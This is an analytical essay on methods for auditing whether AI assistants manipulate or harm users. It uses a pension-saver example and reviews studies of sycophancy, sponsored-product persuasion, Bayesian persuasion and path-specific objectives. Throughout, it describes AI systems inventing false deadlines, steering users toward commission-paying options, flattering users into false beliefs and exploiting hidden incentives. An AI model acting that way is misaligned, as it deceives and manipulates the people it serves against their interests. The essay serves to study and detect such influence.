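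The auditor can shorten the list by looking at Maya's earlier choices. Suppose she once chose a fund with a return of 3 and a risk of 1 over one with a return of 4.2 and a risk of 3. If that choice reflected her preferences, then 3 − *w* is at least 4.2 − 3*w*, so *w* is at least 0.6, and the possible harm in the second row becomes certain. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) works out more generally which conclusions about welfare follow from people's purchases, given the utility functions that could explain those purchases.

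Knowing the assistant's incentives can also help. Perrier derives a limit on how much a person can lose when an AI system with a slightly different objective chooses for them. Suppose an assistant chooses whatever is best for Maya, except that it adds a bonus of 0.5 to the promoted fund's score because the fund's seller pays a commission. It will pick the promoted fund whenever *w* is at most 0.625, and at that value she loses 4 × 0.625 − 2, or 0.5. The bonus is therefore the most she can lose compared with her best option, whatever *w* is. This result is useful if the commission is the assistant's only bias, but an auditor would find that hard to confirm.

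### Using choices as evidence

Economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose, but those choices may depend on how someone presents the options. To draw conclusions anyway, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) separates the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the wording, the default and the time of the decision, which can affect the choice but shouldn't affect its evaluation. One option then counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

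For example, if Maya picks the cheap fund over the expensive one however the form describes them, the method ranks the cheap fund as better for her. If she picks the cheap fund when the form mentions losses and the risky fund when it mentions gains, the method does not rank those two. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that the requirement is so strong that it can leave some options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity in order never to overrule what people choose.

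The method also gives no answer in one version of Case B. Suppose Maya always chooses to save more when she plans for next year and always chooses to spend when payday comes. One could argue that her plans reflect what she really wants, or that she properly appreciates spending only when she has the money. Bernheim and Rangel think that we can't settle this from her choices alone. If they're right, an auditor can't use those choices to determine whether the false deadline that made her save more was good for her.

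In Case A, applying the method requires a judgement about manipulation. Suppose Maya has compared the cheap and expensive funds ten times. She picked the cheap one nine times, and picked the expensive one only when the assistant invented a deadline. The method counts the cheap fund as better for her only if she never picks the expensive one when both are available. If the auditor includes even that one choice, the condition fails, and the auditor can't use the method to conclude that the cheap fund is better for her or that the assistant harmed her.

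Excluding that choice as manipulated would be circular for anyone who accepts the interests condition. Bernheim and Rangel do allow analysts to exclude choices, and they give situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker" as an example of what to exclude if a theory tried to cover every conceivable choice. But under the interests condition, the auditor can't call the deadline manipulative without first finding the harm that the remaining choices were meant to reveal.

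Whole markets raise the same problem. According to the first welfare theorem in economics, a competitive market that meets certain conditions leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier adds the condition that nobody can manipulate other people's autonomy, beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. If a company breaks this condition, the theorem no longer applies. The market outcome may still be efficient, but we can't infer from people's willingness to buy a product that the market is serving them well.

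An auditor can avoid this circularity by excluding choices on other grounds. A rule that excludes choices based on false information about the options would exclude the choice Maya made because of the deadline, and the auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the deadline was manipulative or harmful. The rule wouldn't exclude a choice she made after the assistant had frightened her with accurate pictures of poverty. To decide whether to count that choice, the auditor has to judge when fear impairs someone's thinking, which is also necessary for applying the autonomy condition. So an auditor who uses Maya's choices to measure harm to her interests may have to assess her self-governance first, even though her preferences haven't changed. The auditor doesn't have to do this for the fund that differs only in its fee, because the comparison assumes only that she prefers more money to less.

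### Which baseline to use

The verdict also depends on what the auditor compares the influence with. Suppose the auditor knows that *w* is between 0.6 and 1. Without any assistant, Maya would have stayed in her old fund. With neutral information, she would have found a fund with a return of 5 and a risk of 1.5. A rival company's assistant would have sold her a fund with a return of 5 and a risk of 5.

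| Baseline | Fund Maya would have had | How much worse the promoted fund is |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Return 4, risk 1 | 4*w* − 2, so 0.4 to 2 |
| Neutral information | Return 5, risk 1.5 | 3.5*w* − 1, so 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Rival assistant | Return 5, risk 5 | −1, so she is better off by 1 |

The auditor can be certain that the switch harmed her relative to the first two baselines and benefited her relative to the third. Learning more about her preferences therefore wouldn't settle whether the assistant harmed her.

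The rival is a poor baseline for holding the first assistant responsible for what it did. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief, Eve, would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, but Alice has still harmed him. They get this result by counting only the theft's direct effect on Bob and ignoring its effect on Eve. An auditor could likewise ignore what the rival would have done if the first assistant had left Maya alone. The rival may be the right baseline for other questions, such as whether banning the first assistant would help people like her.

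The choice between no assistant and neutral information as the baseline depends on what the assistant owed Maya, which often involves a judgement about what she could expect. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, but if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, she has. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues note that a customer who doesn't leave a tip seems to harm a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects tips. So if the assistant presents itself as an adviser, neutral information seems the right baseline, while an advertisement need only leave Maya no worse off than silence would have.

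Even an agreed baseline can be hard to observe. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they substituted a recommender that shows content at random, and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts". They then simulated users of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, and used three sets of preferences to score the users' choices.

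| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender trained only for engagement | Recommender trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender is better when judged by current preferences. On the other two baselines, its score is slightly negative and the second recommender does far better. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on records of what the simulated users saw and clicked, and it predicted the natural shifts fairly well. This suggests a company might be able to estimate the baseline from its own logs without showing anyone random content.

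Carroll and colleagues did all of this in a simulation, which they set up so that the recommender would gain from changing people's preferences. They note that real users are more complex. Random content is also a doubtful stand-in for free choice. If an assistant suggested pension funds at random, we would learn little about what Maya would have chosen after careful thought, and she might well do worse than with no assistant at all.

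### Money and injury as proxies

An auditor may look for harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as losing money or getting hurt. Richens and colleagues quote a philosopher's list of such harms, on which harming someone means causing "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". An auditor can find many of these harms in bank statements and medical records without knowing much about what the person values.

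A list of bad states misses losses that leave someone well off. If a thief steals half of a lottery winner's prize, he has harmed her, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. Counting the money lost would capture this harm, but it would also count against the assistant if it persuaded Maya to pay a higher fee for a fund that doesn't invest in weapons, which she may be glad to do. The auditor would also still need a baseline to compare her balance against, since it can fall because of the market.

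Losing money is most reliable as evidence of harm when Maya got nothing in return, as with the two identical funds. The absence of a financial loss is much weaker evidence that no harm occurred. A free companion app might injure nobody and still take up evenings its user would rather have spent with friends. Perrier describes a company that sells its service cheaply but also runs a technology that shapes what its customers notice and want. Someone comparing bills would find nothing wrong, although the customers may be worse off.

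An auditor could instead measure well-being directly, for example by asking users how satisfied they are with their lives. Bernheim argues that direct measurement has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. A general satisfaction score would reflect some of the loss to the app's user, but it would also reflect everything else in her life, so the auditor would need a comparison group to tell how much the app contributed. The auditor could test more narrowly for the suspected harm by asking how many evenings she spends with friends and whether she would like to spend more.

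## Asking what the target would endorse on reflection

An auditor who doesn't know what Maya values can let her make the comparison herself. The auditor gives her the facts and some time, then asks whether she approves of what she did after talking to the assistant. Her answer replaces the value model, at least for that one choice.

Tarsney defines a statement by an AI system as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move what the addressee does "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". A statement can be output of any length, so a whole conversation counts. Because the definition concerns what a statement tends to do, a false deadline that moves most people away from what they would endorse under those conditions is manipulative even if Maya ignores it. He defines deceptive statements the same way, but in terms of beliefs about a question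 instead of behaviour in a choice.

### Semi-ideal conditions

Someone is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a choice if two things are true:

1. She has seen all the available information that is relevant to the choice.
2. She has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. For Maya, this includes the pension scheme's rules and each fund's charges, but not a fund manager's private plan to raise those charges.

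Tarsney's standard is much less demanding than the fully informed, perfectly rational adviser philosophers often imagine. Maya gets only public information and limited time, and she may fail to take the information in or may reason badly. Tarsney sets the standard this low so that evaluators can put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they decide. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational Maya would do, so evaluators who appealed to her would have to rely on their own views about what is rational, which Tarsney thinks would invite paternalism.

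Tarsney uses "endorse" to mean judging behaviour rational or otherwise appropriate for oneself in one's actual circumstances. This usually matches what the person would choose in semi-ideal conditions, but not always. Suppose Maya knows nothing about pensions and should spend a week reading about them before she makes a decision. Her informed self wouldn't spend that week reading, because she has already seen the documents, but she would advise the uninformed Maya to do it. If the standard were what her informed self would *do*, an assistant that told Maya to read the documents would be manipulating her. Tarsney used that standard in an earlier version of his paper and dropped it because of this kind of case.

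### Comparing three choices

To measure how misleading an AI system is, Tarsney proposes comparing people's baseline choices, their choices after exposure to the system, and the choices they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as evaluators can create. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make people choose an option they would consider worse on reflection than the one they would otherwise have chosen.

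Suppose an evaluator gives Maya two weeks to study the scheme's rules and the fund documents. She then scores each option out of ten for how appropriate it was for her at the time she chose. The scores below are invented.

| | Choice without the assistant | Choice after talking to it | Change | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Stay in her current fund: 6 | Expensive fund: 2 | −4 | Yes |
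| Case B | Keep paying in 5 percent: 4 | Pay in 10 percent: 8 | +4 | No |
| Cases C and D | Stay in her current fund: 6 | Risky fund: 7 | +1 | No |

Cases C and D get the same result because Maya judges the risky fund by what people could have known when she chose it. If the evaluator asks her after the fund has lost money, she may find the loss hard to ignore.

One person's scores don't show how an assistant's statements tend to affect people, so evaluators would need to test many people and many kinds of choice. They could assign savers at random to decide with or without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues point out that users cause or want some of the changes that happen while they use a system. The group without the assistant would show how much people would have changed anyway, and the fortnight of reflection would give some indication of which changes they approve of. Carroll and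 colleagues also note that manipulating people in experiments is ethically problematic, so evaluators would probably have to use imaginary pensions or small sums.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose the assistant hides the 10 percent option and steers Maya into a plan that earns the assistant a commission. She would score this plan at 5. If the baseline is what she would have had without the assistant, which she would score at 4, the assistant passes. If the baseline is what she would have chosen with neutral information, the assistant fails, because she would have found the option she scores at 8.

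### Cost and automation

Tarsney says this kind of evaluation is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that evaluating one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. For example, having 500 people spend four hours on each of two choices would take 4,000 hours. Companies can also cheaply fine-tune a model (train it further) for a purpose such as marketing, and a variant may mislead people even if the original doesn't.

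Tarsney therefore wants to automate part of the work with the "defensive systems" he proposes for annotating misleading statements. Developers would use the slow procedure to find out what people conclude after sustained inquiry, then train a defensive system by rewarding comments that move other people towards those conclusions. This would be expensive, but they would need to do it only once for each generation of AI systems. Tarsney cites a 2018 project in which Owain Evans and colleagues explored a similar shortcut, using a few careful judgements and many quick ones to predict the results of long reflection.

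Such a system would still contain a partial value model, because it would have to predict what people endorse. Its predictions might be right for most savers but wrong for Maya if her plans are unusual.

Evans and colleagues later proposed an easier method, in which users ask the AI system whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient. People often can't question an advertisement, and a capable system might discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly without saying anything plainly false.

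### Which harm the test detects

Tarsney's test measures results against the target's own informed standards, which makes it closer to the interests condition than to the autonomy condition. In Case B, the false date cuts Maya's thinking short, so the assistant meets the autonomy condition. But if she endorses saving more, the assistant hasn't manipulated her by Tarsney's definition.

In Case B, the assistant still violates his standard for deception, because it moves her belief about the pension rules away from what she would believe on reflection. The gap is clearer when a trick involves no false belief. In Barnhill's example, a nurse flirts with a heart patient to get him to take his medicine. The nurse passes both tests if the patient would endorse taking it.

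The result also depends on which choice the evaluator asks about. Maya may endorse paying in 10 percent but think she should have checked the rules before deciding. The false deadline is then manipulative with respect to when she decided, but not how much she pays in.

The test also differs from the interests condition because people sometimes endorse sacrificing their own interests. Suppose Maya would, on reflection, choose to spend her money on her mother's care and accept a poorer retirement. An assistant that talks her into saving the money may leave her better off, but by this definition it has manipulated her.

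Tarsney's definition also makes an honest list of a vaccine's side effects manipulative if it frightens off people who would endorse the vaccination after reading about it for a week. The harm-based standards he rejects have the same result. But his remedy is to add context, and concealing the side effects would probably count as deception.

He judges outcomes instead of processes for two reasons. First, influence can bypass deliberation without being objectionable, as when a system uses people's intuitions and mental shortcuts to lead them to wise choices. Second, the practical danger lies in the effects. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous regardless of how it works internally.

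These are good reasons to measure outcomes, but they don't show that evaluators can ignore the process. An assistant that has learned to hurry Maya into saving more could use the same method to sell her an expensive fund. Tarsney's test would reveal this only if the evaluators happened to include a choice where the method led to a bad outcome.

Ignoring the system's internal states also means that honest mistakes can count as deception or manipulation. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes this objection to Tarsney's definition of deceptive statements. In his example, a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user this and links to a forum as evidence. The statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, though the model has only repeated an error. Similarly, an assistant that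 misread the pension rules and reported the wrong deadline in good faith could count as manipulating Maya. This may be acceptable in a safety test, since she loses the same amount either way, but the developer would still have to find out whether the assistant had made a mistake or learned to mislead.

### When reflection is unreliable

Some people reason badly no matter how much time they have. Suppose a gambler believes that a lottery number is "due" because it hasn't come up for months. He spends a week with the best books on probability and still endorses buying tickets. An assistant that talks him out of it with a clear explanation has moved him away from what he would endorse on reflection, so by this test its explanation was manipulative. Tarsney could reply that the explanation is available information and should have been included with the books. But that reply works only if the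 evaluator presents the explanation as clearly as the assistant did.

A more general difficulty is that what people endorse may depend on how the information is presented. No one could read all the available information about pensions, so someone has to select and order it. The wording matters too, as it did for Gorin's elderly patient. An evaluator could show people both the survival rate and the death rate in random order and check whether the order changes what they endorse.

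Evaluators might also be tempted to save money by having a chatbot guide people's reflection. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied a randomised trial in which young adults reflected on their careers over four days, either by talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by writing answers to nearly identical questions. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

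Nepal and colleagues then analysed all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies. The chatbot had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise was not linked to the outcomes. Participants whom the chatbot pressed most often to decide ended up with the most doubts, although it may have pressed them because they were already hesitant.

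More doubt doesn't necessarily mean worse reflection. But nearly the same questions left people in different states of mind depending on whether they answered them with a chatbot or on a form, which is a problem for Tarsney's test. An evaluator should at least check that people endorse the same options whichever format they use.

Even careful reflection starts from the values a person already has. If a year with the assistant has turned Maya into a devoted saver, she may endorse saving nearly everything, and then anything the assistant does to keep her saving will pass the test. The evaluator could ask similar people who never used the assistant, but would then have to decide how much weight to give her earlier and later selves.

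*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also requiring that a person's value judgements be authentic. The paper analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it might disempower users. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs inaccurate, her value judgements inauthentic or her actions misaligned with her values. For example, an assistant might pressure someone, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. She might then endorse clearing the forest, but her judgement would count as inauthentic. Applying this requirement involves knowing which values are really hers. Transcripts seldom show that, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

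Finally, there may be nothing definite that Maya would endorse. Suppose she prefers one fund on Monday and another on Thursday after reading the same documents. She has no settled judgement for an assistant to move her away from, so it could always steer her to the fund that pays it a commission and still pass the test. Asking people twice would at least identify such choices, and the evaluator could then judge the assistant's methods instead.

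### Later regret and objection after disclosure

Two simpler tests don't require recreating semi-ideal conditions. An evaluator can ask people later whether they regret their choice, or tell them how the influence worked and ask whether they object to it.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Maya endorse the choice in semi-ideal conditions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will she regret it? | Only if she learns about the cheaper funds | Probably not | Probably, because she lost money |
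| Would she object if she knew how the assistant influenced her? | Yes | Depends on how much she minds the lie | Probably not |

Regret is a useful warning, but its absence is poor evidence that no harm was done, because regret depends on luck and on what people find out. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and acted on them. Someone who still believes such a theory has no reason to regret acting on it. Immediate approval is even less reassuring, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the study's method flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

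Asking whether the target would object is closer to the autonomy condition, because it concerns the method of influence rather than its result. It resembles Christman's question of whether someone would have resisted developing a desire if she had attended to the process. But people can object to influence that leaves their self-governance intact. A man might be furious to learn that a company had designed a chatbot to change his mind about vaccines, even if the chatbot only showed him accurate evidence.

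The evaluator also has to know how the influence worked, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) were often swayed by AI summaries they had marked as unhelpful. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people gave the highest ratings for persuasiveness to AI models that shared their opinions, although those models changed people's opinions least.

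Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to testing for objections. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of readers chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Readers could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they made this decision again after learning which books were sponsored.

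In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group had kept it at first, so the fall amounts to roughly one in seven of those people. The share fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had generated "genuine conviction".

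That conclusion seems too strong, because the alternative was a dollar rather than the book the reader would otherwise have chosen. The groups also included people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. And someone can resent the chatbot's methods but still want the novel. A better version would have readers choose a book before they talk to the chatbot. Those who switched could then spend time with both books and say which they preferred, which would approximate Tarsney's test. They could say separately whether they objected to how the chatbot had influenced them.

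Telling people about an influence may not stop it. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same pattern for a chatbot instructed to treat users' behaviour as justified. Someone who learns how she was influenced may therefore still be under that influence when she says she doesn't mind.

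## Measuring damage to self-governance

An evaluator may be able to tell that the assistant interfered with Maya's thinking even if they can't work out what she would endorse. In Cases A and B, the deadline was false and she hurried because of it. The evaluator can establish both facts without knowing whether she would rather save or travel. So it seems possible to detect process harm without a value model, but doing so still requires a standard for how people should be influenced. The four methods below rely on different standards.

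| Method | What the evaluator measures | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | How often the assistant uses them | That they usually damage reasoning |
| Rational updating | How far beliefs move beyond what the evidence supports | How strong the evidence is, and which evidence counts |
| Causal paths | How much of the effect runs through moods or biases | Which paths are legitimate |
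| Dependence on the goal | How far choices change with the side the assistant favours | How much an adviser's goal should matter |

### Lists of manipulative techniques

The easiest method is to list manipulative techniques and count them in transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues used eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They had a language model look for these in each of the assistant's replies and checked its judgements against 5,401 human annotations. They had validated the model only on conversations about public policy, so they didn't use it to count techniques in their finance and health experiments.

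That caution seems right, because whether an item on the list is manipulative depends on context. "You only have until Friday" is false urgency in Cases A and B, but it would be a helpful reminder if the fund really were closing. A judge who sees only the transcript can't tell which it is. Induced self-doubt is even harder to judge, because "Are you sure you remember that correctly?" may be gaslighting or good advice to someone who has misread a pension statement.

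*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It classifies "reflective summary", where a chatbot restates what the user has said, as sycophantic, and reports it in 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages. The classification may be reasonable for these logs, because the chatbots often went on to tell users that their ideas were unique and important. But a therapist might restate a patient's words just to check that she has understood them.

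People don't fully agree about such cases either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how manipulative 17 conversations were. Their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A list of techniques can also leave out some forms of influence. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes influence through framing, the order of topics and warmth, as when a system gently repeats one option until it feels like the user's own idea. None of the eight techniques clearly covers this. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid all eight might therefore get one that still steers people in ways that checking against the list wouldn't reveal.

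### Comparison with rational belief updating

Another method is to compare how far people's beliefs moved with how far the evidence should have moved them. The usual standard is Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Maya thinks the promoted fund has a 50 percent chance of doing better than her current one, which is odds of 1 to 1. The assistant shows her a report that is twice as likely to appear if the promoted fund is better. Her odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If she is 85 percent sure after the conversation, her belief has moved 18 points too far.

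We can't attribute all 18 points to the assistant, because people depart from Bayes' rule even without an assistant. *BASIL* (2025) lists some well-documented ways, such as ignoring how common something was beforehand or updating too little. So the evaluator needs a control group that reads the same report without the assistant. If similar savers in that group end up 72 percent sure on average, they overreact by 5 points on their own, and the assistant accounts for the other 13.

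Researchers can also model the overreaction. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) discusses several models, including one by the economist David Grether that raises the prior odds and the strength of the evidence to separate powers. Both powers are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. In this example, the power on the evidence would be about 1.4 for the control group and 2.5 for Maya. The paper also tests whether the order of the evidence matters. It shouldn't if the pieces are independent, but it did for the language models in the paper's simulations. An evaluator could run the same test on people to find out whether an assistant gains anything by presenting the facts in a particular order.

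The method has trouble detecting plain lies. If the assistant has always been reliable, Maya can reasonably believe that Friday is the deadline, so her belief doesn't deviate from what her evidence supports. To detect the damage in Cases A and B, the evaluator has to compare her belief with what *true* evidence would support. Bayes' rule also covers only beliefs, and the assistant could nag her into raising her contributions without changing any of her beliefs.

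### How selected evidence steers a rational target

Even someone who updates perfectly on true evidence can be steered by whoever chooses the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

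His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant has a 50 percent chance of being guilty (30 out of 60). The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, though she knows that only 30 are guilty. She would have convicted 30 after a fully revealing investigation and none without an investigation.

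Bayes' rule allows this because it restricts only the judge's *average* belief. She is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages out to the original 30 percent. The prosecutor gains by making her just sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible. Although she knows exactly what he is doing, she decides 70 cases correctly, no more than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

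A company selling pension funds could do the same by commissioning tests that all good funds and many bad ones pass. A rational buyer who knew this might still buy one.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found a related result for chatbots that aren't promoting a particular view. They simulated a user who starts undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she gives an opinion and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whichever best supports what she just said.

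Even when the chatbot could report only true facts and only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, simulated users became 99 percent sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. These users assumed that the chatbot was impartial, so they arguably overestimated their evidence. Even users who knew that it might be sycophantic, and reasoned correctly about how it chose its facts, also did worse than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of its replies were sycophantic.

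Chandra and colleagues treat their model as an upper limit on how well people can resist such a chatbot. That seems too strong, since the simulated user has no other source of information and a real one could ask a doctor. Still, their simulations and the judge's case both show that steering can occur even when the deviation is zero.

### Separating reasons from moods

A third method separates an influence's effect according to the path it takes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can change people's judgements through feelings rather than the merits of an argument. To measure this, an evaluator could randomly assign savers one of four messages about the promoted fund. The percentages below are invented.

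| Message | Share who choose the fund | Share if the message couldn't change their fear |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral greeting | 20% | 20% |
| Facts about the fund | 30% | 30% |
| Frightening pictures of poverty | 45% | 20% |
| Facts and pictures | 60% | 30% |

Facts and pictures together raise the share by 40 points. If fear stayed the same, the increase would be 10 points, so the other 30 depend on fear.

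This works for a single message but not for a long conversation. Suppose Maya learns early on that her current fund has done badly. This gives her a reason to switch, but it also makes her more anxious later, and the anxiety affects her choice too. To separate the two effects, we would have to observe what she would choose if she could reason from the fact but was only as anxious as she would have been without learning it. No experiment can show us that. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, accept that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step. Researchers can calculate them in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions.

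Farquhar and colleagues mainly want to use causal paths to train AI systems. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They remove the system's incentive to change those beliefs instead of specifying which beliefs are desirable.

Ordinary training rewards an action *a* for all its effects, including those that run through the delicate state *Z*. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if *Z* had developed the way it would have under a default action *ā*:

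- Ordinary objective: choose *a* to maximise *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ)
- Path-specific objective: choose *a* to maximise *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ̄)

*U* is the expected reward, *Z*ₐ is the delicate state that follows from the action, and *Z*ₐ̄ is the one that would have followed from the default. Designers can estimate *Z*ₐ̄ by simulating a trusted system, predicting how the state usually develops, or assuming it stays at its starting value.

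In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path.

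The last column of the table shows how Maya's assistant would score under this objective if savers' fear were the delicate state and the greeting were the default action. Both messages score 30, so the assistant would neither gain nor lose by adding pictures to the facts. The objective removes the incentive to frighten people but doesn't give the assistant a reason to avoid it.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. They also point out that a system could radicalise a user without any incentive to do so, if the content that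 most interests him happens to be radicalising.

### Dependence on the influencer's goal

The fourth method tests whether people's choices follow the assistant's goal. The evaluator gives the assistant a fixed set of facts about two pension funds, X and Y, and tells it to favour X with half of the savers and Y with the other half. A separate group gets a neutral presentation of the same facts, with X listed first for half of them and Y for the rest. The results might be:

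| | Choose X when X is favoured or listed first | Choose X when Y is favoured or listed first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a side to favour | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Neutral presentation | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The 5-point gap measures how easily a trivial change sways these savers, and the 35-point gap measures how far their choices depend on the assistant's goal. If nobody defies the assistant, then out of every 100 savers, 35 choose whichever fund it favours, 35 choose X regardless, and 30 choose Y regardless. If some savers do the opposite of what it recommends, more than 35 must be following it. The evaluator can measure this without knowing which fund is better for anyone.

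A large gap shows control, but the savers may still be reasoning well. If Maya has good reason to trust the assistant, its recommendation is itself evidence. If the two funds are almost equally good, a small consideration can reasonably decide between them. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reasons perfectly, yet she convicts 60 percent of defendants when the prosecutor designs the investigation. She would convict nobody if a designer who wanted acquittals ordered no tests, so the gap would be 60 percentage points.

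The evaluator can exclude some of these explanations. If the assistant has to state every fact, it can't steer people by leaving facts out. If savers also know that a coin toss decided which fund it favours, its recommendation is no longer evidence of which fund is better. The evaluator can also make one fund clearly better for the savers' goals in the experiment. If a large gap remains under these conditions, it is much harder to explain as good reasoning.

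Few experiments have measured such a gap directly. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to argue for one side or the other, but they compared its effect with that of slanted information cards and didn't report the difference between the sides. *The Hidden Puppet Master* comes closer. Participants' odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful hidden incentive. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, the chatbot also got readers to choose sponsored books far more often than chance would explain, but it could choose what to say about each book, so the facts weren't fixed.

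The method misses sycophancy because a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever opinion the user already holds. To detect it, the evaluator would have to vary the user's initial opinion and see whether the chatbot's arguments change to match.

### Loss of autonomy over time

These methods measure the effect on particular beliefs or choices, but an assistant could leave each of Maya's choices intact and still gradually weaken her ability to choose. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) offers a definition that evaluators could test. It uses "preference inversion" for cases where three things are true at once:

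- The person prefers to keep delegating a task to AI.
- She can no longer do the task to a set standard by herself.
- She discounts or denies the loss.

If Maya has the assistant manage her pension because she is busy, and she either can still compare two funds or knows that she has lost the skill, she is delegating in the ordinary way. An evaluator could check whether she has kept the skill by having her compare funds without help before and after a year with the assistant. Few people regret being unable to do long division, so someone also has to decide which skills matter.

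*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) represents autonomy as a quantity that drifts and fluctuates during an interaction and runs down as the user processes information. But this quantity is the user's *sense* of control. Maya may feel fully in control when she hurries to meet the false deadline, and less so when someone shows her forty pages of accurate fund rules. Such a model could help designers avoid overwhelming people, but it doesn't measure self-governance.

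Perrier compares an AI system's objective with the user's welfare, which requires putting both on a common scale. The evaluator would therefore need the value model that the other methods avoid.

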